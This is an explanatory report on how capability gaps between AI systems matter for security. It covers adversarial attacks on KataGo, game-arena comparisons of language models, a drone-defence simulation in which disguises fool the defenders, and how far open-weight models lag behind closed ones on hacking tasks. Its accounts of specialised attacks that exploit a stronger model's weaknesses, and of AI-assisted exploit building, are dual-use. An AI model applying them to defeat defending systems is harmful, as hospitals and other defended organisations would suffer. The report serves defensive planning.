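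Go is usually scored so that draws can't happen, so differences in strength show up fully in the results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program ELF OpenGo won all twenty of its games against leading professionals. That record suggests a lead of at least 300 Elo points. Its successor KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training, and later KataGo networks had about thirty times as much.

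### Training and thinking time in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and whoever first connects their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used the game to measure how playing strength depends on computing power. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. He then played 2,800 saved versions of these networks against one another.

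Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points. A player with k times its opponent's training therefore leads by

D = 500 × log₁₀(k).

Doubling the training gives a lead of 150 points and a win rate of about 70%, which Jones rounds to two games in three. A 100-point lead takes about 1.6 times the training.

Jones notes that a simple model gives nearly the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two times in three. If Hex works like this, a better player has more good ideas to choose from, but the weaker one sometimes has the best idea. Jones says the similarity could be a coincidence.

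Playing strength rose smoothly, which supports the view that neighbouring generations should get similar results. Jones cautions that the smooth rise could be a peculiarity of Hex and its simple rules.

He also measured how far thinking during the game can replace training. AlphaZero examines possible continuations before each move, and the more it examines, the better it plays. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training was worth about fifteen times as much thinking. For other ratios, the thinking needed to make up for k times less training is

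s = k^1.18,

so a player with half the training needs about 2.3 times the thinking.

Developers pay for training once, while users pay for thinking on every move. A hospital's defending agent has to think all year, but an intruder has to think only during the attack, so making up for an older model with extra thinking costs the intruder much less than it costs the hospital. In Jones's tests, though, the gains from more thinking levelled off for each network.

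The strength gained from additional training may also vary between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that strength also rises predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but at a different rate than for Jones's Hex players. They suggest that the games or the network design could explain the difference. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that such regularities let a developer calculate in advance how much computing power a given strength will take. A rival can use the same calculation to work out how much it needs to catch up.

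### Beating KataGo from below

Wang and colleagues tested whether a much weaker player could beat a superhuman one by specialising against it. They trained an attacker that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't see the network's parameters.

Wang and colleagues' earliest attacker used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technical count of the score. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

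Researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. In Hex, more search predictably made up for less training, but it helped KataGo only modestly against this attack.

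But the attacker plays Go badly. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because Elo assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. If KataGo is rated 1,000 points above an amateur who beats the attacker, the formula gives the attacker less than a 0.3% chance against KataGo, but it actually won 97% of the time.

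A rating averages a player's results over the opponents it has faced. It predicts results well against similar opponents, but a highly rated player can still lose to a specialist who has found one weakness and is bad at everything else. A hospital could run the best model on the market and still lose to a criminal group with an older one, if the group has worked out an attack that works on the newer model.

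The group would need a way to practise. Wang and colleagues' attacker could query KataGo without limit, and anybody who can buy access to GPT-6 Astra can test tricks on it. An unfamiliar defender is safer, since the KataGo attacker won only 6.1% of games against a different program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from game records and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero by hand.

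### Trying to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker soon lost all 50 games against a retrained network that did little search. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. The first was KataGo's latest network, from May 2024, for which the developers had kept adding practice positions. A newly trained attacker still won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and a ring attack beat that as well.

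Their most ambitious defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. Afterwards, they played all ten versions of the attacker against all ten versions of the defender. A one-round lead generally decided who won, as attackers usually beat defenders from earlier rounds, and defenders that thought ahead even a little usually beat attackers from earlier rounds.

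These results are weaker evidence that the newer side wins than they first appear, because the attackers were still poor Go players and each one's advantage came from training against its particular defender. The deciding factor was having adapted most recently, which a side with an older general-purpose model can also do.

The final defender was better protected than the original but far from safe. The last attacker in the series beat it 42% of the time at 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained against none of the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. Wang and colleagues thought that enough training of this kind might eventually make attacks take too much compute to be practical. Attacking the final defender took more compute when it searched more positions per move, but not enough to deter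 attackers.

### Language models by generation

Kaggle Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle, has AI models play games against each other. According to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), it opened with chess in August 2025 and had added poker and Werewolf by early 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), published in November, rates 39 models in ten games, based on 147,015 matches. The overall rating gives each game equal weight and counts a draw as half a win. The table shows the change in Elo rating at each release step.

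| Release step | All ten games | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | −25 | +234 | −53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | +56 | +338 | +12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | +70 | +71 | +65 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +76 | +352 | +100 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −62 | −111 | +5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | +92 | +302 | +22 |

The newer model isn't always the better player. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index but well behind it in these games. When a newer model did play better, the size of its lead depended on the game. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol implies an expected score of 85% in chess, 53% in poker and 63% overall. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was 70 points in these games and, by a rough estimate, at least about 250 in CyberArena.

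Some of the chess gap may come from how reliably models make legal moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's early chess rules, under which a model lost if it proposed four illegal moves in a row. Weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large improvement in chess from Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3.

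Two models with similar overall ratings can also have different strengths. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level in an earlier round of Plomecka and colleagues' ratings, but Opus 5 beat Sol in every board game except chess, and Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches.

Sometimes a newer model's main advantage is its lower price. GPT-6.1 Sol is within 6 points of GPT-5.5 overall and costs about a tenth as much per turn. The two would split a long match almost evenly, but an attacker could afford about ten times as many attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol.

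Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared ten models from early 2026 in chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which eight players talk and vote to find the two secret werewolves among them. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and ranked fourth in chess.

Their poker results also contain a mild version of the KataGo surprise. The models played 900,000 hands, and each pair played every deal twice with the cards swapped, which removed much of the luck. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most money overall, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, though nobody had trained it to beat them. GPT-5 mini raised on 98% of the hands where it acted first, and the two Gemini models folded to such raises more often than any other model. Its constant raising probably won many small pots from cautious opponents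 but lost money to bolder ones.

The kind of contest can matter more than the size of the lead. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated that a side 400 points weaker in general ability succeeds about 52% of the time in debate but only 13.5% in Mafia, a game much like Werewolf.

### Defending a perimeter

On Zero Energy, AISI varied the attacker's model and kept the target the same. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, October 2026) varied the defenders' model instead. In its simulation, four defenders protected an area on a flat map for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. The intruders always ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model. The defenders ran on either the same model or GPT-6.1 Sol, which is close to the frontier, so the gap between the two models is wider than one release step.

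The researchers also varied how the defenders made decisions. In some teams, one commander gave everybody orders. In others, the defenders bid for tasks in an automatic auction, and the model either chose from a few preset options or set the bidding priorities freely. The table shows how often at least one intruder got through. The auction results come from runs with four intruders.

| Defending team | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-6.1 Sol |
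|---|---|---|
| Auction, preset options | 7 of 30 | – |
| Auction, free choice | 23 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Commander, accurate reports | 15 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Commander, one defender sending false reports | 22 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

The better model helped a great deal when the team let it make important decisions. When the cheap model could choose freely, it searched too little, and intruders went unseen for more than half the time they were present. But when the team limited it to preset options, it protected the area as well as the better model did with full freedom. A hospital might get more from limiting what its agent can decide than from upgrading it, at least for routine work.

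The commander results suggest that an upgrade helps more when reports are false. The better model cut the number of breaches from 22 to 4 with false reports, but its advantage with accurate reports could be due to chance.

Ullah and colleagues then added birds and civilian drones to the airspace and gave the models a picture of each object. GPT-6.1 Sol never lost a defender by chasing the wrong thing, while each team on the cheap model lost between 3 and 5 of its 20 defenders. Next, they replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. GPT-6.1 Sol's two teams then destroyed only 4 and 2 of 20 intruders, down from 20 and 14. Adding one sentence warning that intruders might look like birds raised both teams to 14. The cheap model often ignored disguised intruders even after the warning.

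A simple trick wiped out most of the better model's lead, and a simple warning, which helped only the better model, restored much of it. These last tests covered only five starting positions for each team.

The simulation also paused while a model generated a decision, which favours the slower model. GPT-6.1 Sol, the better model, typically took 5.7 seconds per decision, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took 2 seconds. Without the pauses, GPT-6.1 Sol could make about 7 decisions in a 40-second attack and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could make 20.

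### What carries over to a real contest

Attackers return for repeated attempts, much as players meet repeatedly in a match. The total score decides a match, but a hospital may not recover from a single successful attack. In the Stockfish figures, version 17 wins about 9 of every 100 game pairs against version 18. Over ten pairs, it would almost certainly lose the match but would have roughly a 60% chance of winning at least one pair.

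The KataGo attackers succeeded by training against one opponent that didn't change, and a hospital that leaves its agent and instructions unchanged for months gives criminals the same opportunity. Changing them regularly should make old tricks less reliable, though a determined attacker can find new ones, as happened after KataGo was repaired.

Players swap colours and seats to make games fair, but a real defender has the advantage of knowing its own network and can prepare before anyone attacks. Go gives a rough idea of how much such a head start helps, because a weaker player can begin with extra stones. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, including a superhuman program. Similarly, alias2-mini kept Opus 4.6 out of the MHBench networks by locking every machine before the attack reached it. But even a large head start can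 fail against a specialist, as when the team's Go expert gave a KataGo program nine stones and still won with the ring attack.

An agent defending a hospital's network also lacks the fixed rules that KataGo had. KataGo learned from an enormous number of practice games in which the legal moves never changed. A hospital's network changes with every software update, and an intruder can do things that no designer listed as a move, such as reading the defending agent's instructions. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used either of its weaknesses until they searched for them. A hospital's agent probably has more weaknesses of this kind, because it has less practice and a less predictable opponent.

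## Whether the gap is shrinking or growing

The criminals who broke into organisations that were slow to patch in the autumn of 2026 relied largely on older and open-weight models. The lag between open-weight models and the frontier determines how much warning a hospital gets after a model first gains a new attacking skill and before anybody can download a model that has it. Researchers can measure this lag by testing open-weight models alongside closed ones, which people can use only through the developer.

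The lag in months fell for hacking between 2025 and the summer of 2026, but it seems to have grown a little for general ability. Neither result shows whether the gap in ability is shrinking, because AI may now improve more in a month than it did a year ago.

### How researchers count the months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by finding the closed model that did about as well as each open-weight model on 70 short hacking tasks, then counting the months between their releases. Each model gets five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February at every difficulty level, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. Internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of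 6 to 10 months.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

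The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, but in overall ability it matched only GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, the newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so Epoch puts the lag at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch counts back from October, whereas AISI counts back from the open model's release. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month by October, so AISI's method would give a lag of less than six months, which is within AISI's own range.

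The starting date matters because a lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows this with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. He takes a general index from Artificial Analysis and finds the first day on which a public closed model reached the open model's score. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although it was still the best open model. If each new open model is L days behind at release and a new one arrives every T days, the average lag is

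average lag = L + T/2.

With L at 64 and T at 90, the daily average is 109 days, so it can be much longer than the lag on release day.

Epoch AI's figures for general ability are daily averages of this kind. Epoch found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which Edwards and Emberson (2026) describe as slightly larger in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Both figures would be higher if Epoch's rule for calling two models level were less lenient.

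*How far behind are open models* uses a different method on 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model to cross each one and the first open model to do so. From about 110 such lags, it found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

| Measurement | What it tested | Lag |
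|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
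| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days |

### Why the figures disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which skill to measure. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. This helps defenders, because a supplier can look for flaws almost as well with a free model as with the best closed one. But GLM-5.3 was still good enough at building exploits to produce the Firefox exploits in Epoch's test.

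Public tests also overstate how well open models perform. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 6 points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the gap was 36 points. *How far behind are open models* suggests that developers of open models fail to filter test questions out of their training data, or train their models to do well on the tests. It adds that private tests might overstate the lag, because testers often protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals.

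A hospital worried about intruders should probably plan around the lag on long hacking tasks, about six or seven months in 2026. The 93-day figure comes from a general index, so it is weak evidence of how well Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive abilities, so Kimi may be further behind on hacking than in other areas. That protection may not last, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

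These lags all measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open models. The hospital wants to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. The two times are the same only if the lag stays constant.

### From months to ability

We can convert a lag in months into a gap in ability if we know how fast frontier models are improving. AISI measures this by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task takes an expert, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Using results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

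With a lag of L months and a doubling time of d months, the frontier is

n = L/d

doublings ahead and can complete tasks 2ⁿ times as long. At 4.7 months per doubling, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months is 1.3 to 2.1 doublings, so the closed frontier could complete tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the best open models could. The July 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings, or tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On this calculation the gap shrank.

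But the 4.7-month doubling time is based on progress up to February 2026. The lag that AISI found in GLM-5.2 covers February to June, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out well above the earlier trend. If, for illustration, the doubling time had halved to 2.35 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months would be 1.7 to 3.0 doublings, and the gap would have grown even though the lag fell. The gap would be unchanged at a doubling time of a little over three months.

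The 2025 figure is also somewhat uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would make the 2025 gap smaller than the later estimate implies.

| Doubling time | Gap in 2025, in doublings | Gap in July 2026, in doublings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months throughout | 1.3 to 2.1 | 0.9 to 1.5 | Smaller |
| 4.7 months, then 2.35 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 1.7 to 3.0 | Larger |
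| 8 months, then 4.7 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.5 | Slightly larger |

The evidence since February suggests faster progress. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in February. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, which puts it about five months behind by this measure. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The frontier gained about 12 steps in those five months, roughly what an expert covers in a full working day. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy, where its predecessor always failed, also suggests an unusually fast pace.

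General ability shows a similar pattern. On Raschka's index, Amazon's open model Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by 14 points and 84 days. Kimi trails Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, by 31 points and 93 days. If each older closed model scored close to the open model it is paired with, the frontier score rose about twice as much in the latest three months as in the previous three.

Epoch AI's comparison of points is less clear. The average gap rose from 7 points in October 2025 to 8 in May 2026, but Epoch re-estimated the scale in between. Comparing individual models within the May data is fairer. There, GPT-5 scored about 4 points above Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model released two weeks earlier, and GPT-5.5 scored nearly 7 points above Kimi K2.6, released three days earlier. This suggests the gap has widened, though each score is uncertain by several points.

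AISI can't settle the question with its current tasks, because Mythos Preview already solves the longest ones. It needs longer tasks, timed by human experts, and results for open and closed models from the same month. The gap has shrunk since 2025 if the best closed model of June 2026 could complete tasks only twice as long as GLM-5.2 could, and it has grown if that model could complete tasks five or more times as long.

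### Open against closed

The measured lags compare models at full strength. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which a criminal with an ordinary account would face. Open models offer much less resistance. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. The gap between what criminals can do with open and closed models may therefore be much smaller than the tests suggest, and an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may do better with an open one.

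Open models are also cheaper. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 at list prices and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Spending $85 on GLM-5.2 as well would add fewer than two steps, based on the earlier estimate that ten times the tokens adds about six. The gain may be even smaller, since GLM-5.2 stalled with most of its budget left.

It is less clear how much harm follows when an open model catches up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3 crossed the capability threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming. For more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of much change. He expected incidents to grow faster, not a sudden jump in danger. After the October disclosures, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous. His argument is reasonable for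 the first weeks, but criminals need time to learn a new tool, and the NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### Rival against rival

The gap between the leading closed developers is much smaller. On Epoch's general index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 points. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. A 3-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch has measured since 2024, or less if progress has sped up.

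These leads also change quickly. In early September, Google's newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157. Gemini 4 Argon arrived about six weeks later and scored 9 points more. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so the earlier score may have understated Google's capability at the time, but a rival that looks a generation behind can catch up within one release.

The top developers' models are nearly equal in general ability, so a hospital could fall further behind by postponing an upgrade for a few months than by picking the second-best developer.

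The small gap is also some evidence that a lead does not yet compound. If AI systems doing AI research were already pulling one company away from the others, the leaders' scores should be spreading out, but in October they were close together. However, that is only one month of data on released models, and the strongest evidence of faster research comes from inside one company.

### Public against unreleased

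METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside account of progress on models that the public can't use. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times.

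At that pace, a four-month lag contains as much progress as 7.6 months used to. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, so four months would equal 4.4 to 11.6 months at the old pace. The estimate covers well-defined tasks and may not apply to messier work such as breaking into a defended network.

It also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of the general trend, but METR notes that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

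METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If rivals get the same help from their own models, they all speed up and the leaders may stay level with each other. The gap would then grow mainly for those with weaker models or less computing power, including many open-weight developers.

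METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to unreleased models. People who saw private data still disagreed about what it meant. Anthropic judged in an August report that its July models were below its early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

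Outsiders therefore don't know how far the best unreleased models are ahead of the public ones. Announced releases show only part of the delay:

- Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October.
- Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model.
- OpenAI and Anthropic let only registered organisations use their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

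These dates don't show when a developer first had the model working internally. If that was two months before release, open models that trail the public frontier by 4 to 7 months trail the unreleased one by 6 to 9. For a hospital facing ordinary criminals, the extra two months are mostly more time to prepare. But if a state has stolen an unreleased model, the hospital's defences trail the attacker by those two months even if it upgrades on release day.

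### Longer work without people

A gap of one doubling means more when a model works for longer without help. Suppose a model's chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, and the weaker model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of some length h. On a task of length t it succeeds with probability

P = 0.8^(t/h),

and a model one doubling ahead succeeds with probability 0.8^(t/2h).

| Length of task | Weaker model | Stronger model |
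|---|---|---|
| h | 80% | 89% |
| 3h | 51% | 72% |
| 10h | 11% | 33% |
| 30h | 0.1% | 3.5% |

The stronger model succeeds only slightly more often on the shortest task, but three times as often on a task ten times as long. This would help explain why AISI found a longer lag on simulated networks than on short tasks. Reliability may fall faster or slower with task length than these figures imply, because AISI's tasks are too short to measure how quickly it falls for the newest models.

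Supervision removes much of this difference. If a person checks the work after every stretch of length h and has failures redone, a job of ten stretches takes the weaker model 12.5 tries on average and the stronger one 11.2. The weaker model needs about 12% more tries but still finishes. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* similarly says that frontier models are clearly better at programming when nobody looks at the code, but that a much weaker open model can serve an experienced developer who supervises it closely. A skilled intruder can supervise an old model in the same way, so the gap should matter most to attackers who lack the skill or the time.

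The advantage also shrinks once both models can complete the task. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which each run is a long series of connected decisions. In six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. A newer model's lead was decisive only at the hardest difficulty, where GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while the other models tested won almost none.

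The same thing is happening on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. The lead is still large, but an attacker who can afford more attempts no longer needs the best model to get through a weak, unmonitored network.

A hospital's defending agent has no such finishing point, because it has to keep working for as long as the network exists. An older agent left alone for months could accumulate mistakes that a newer one would avoid, such as leaving the factory password on a monitoring system. A daily human review would catch many of them, but not always in time, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over AISI's hardest network in less than a day.
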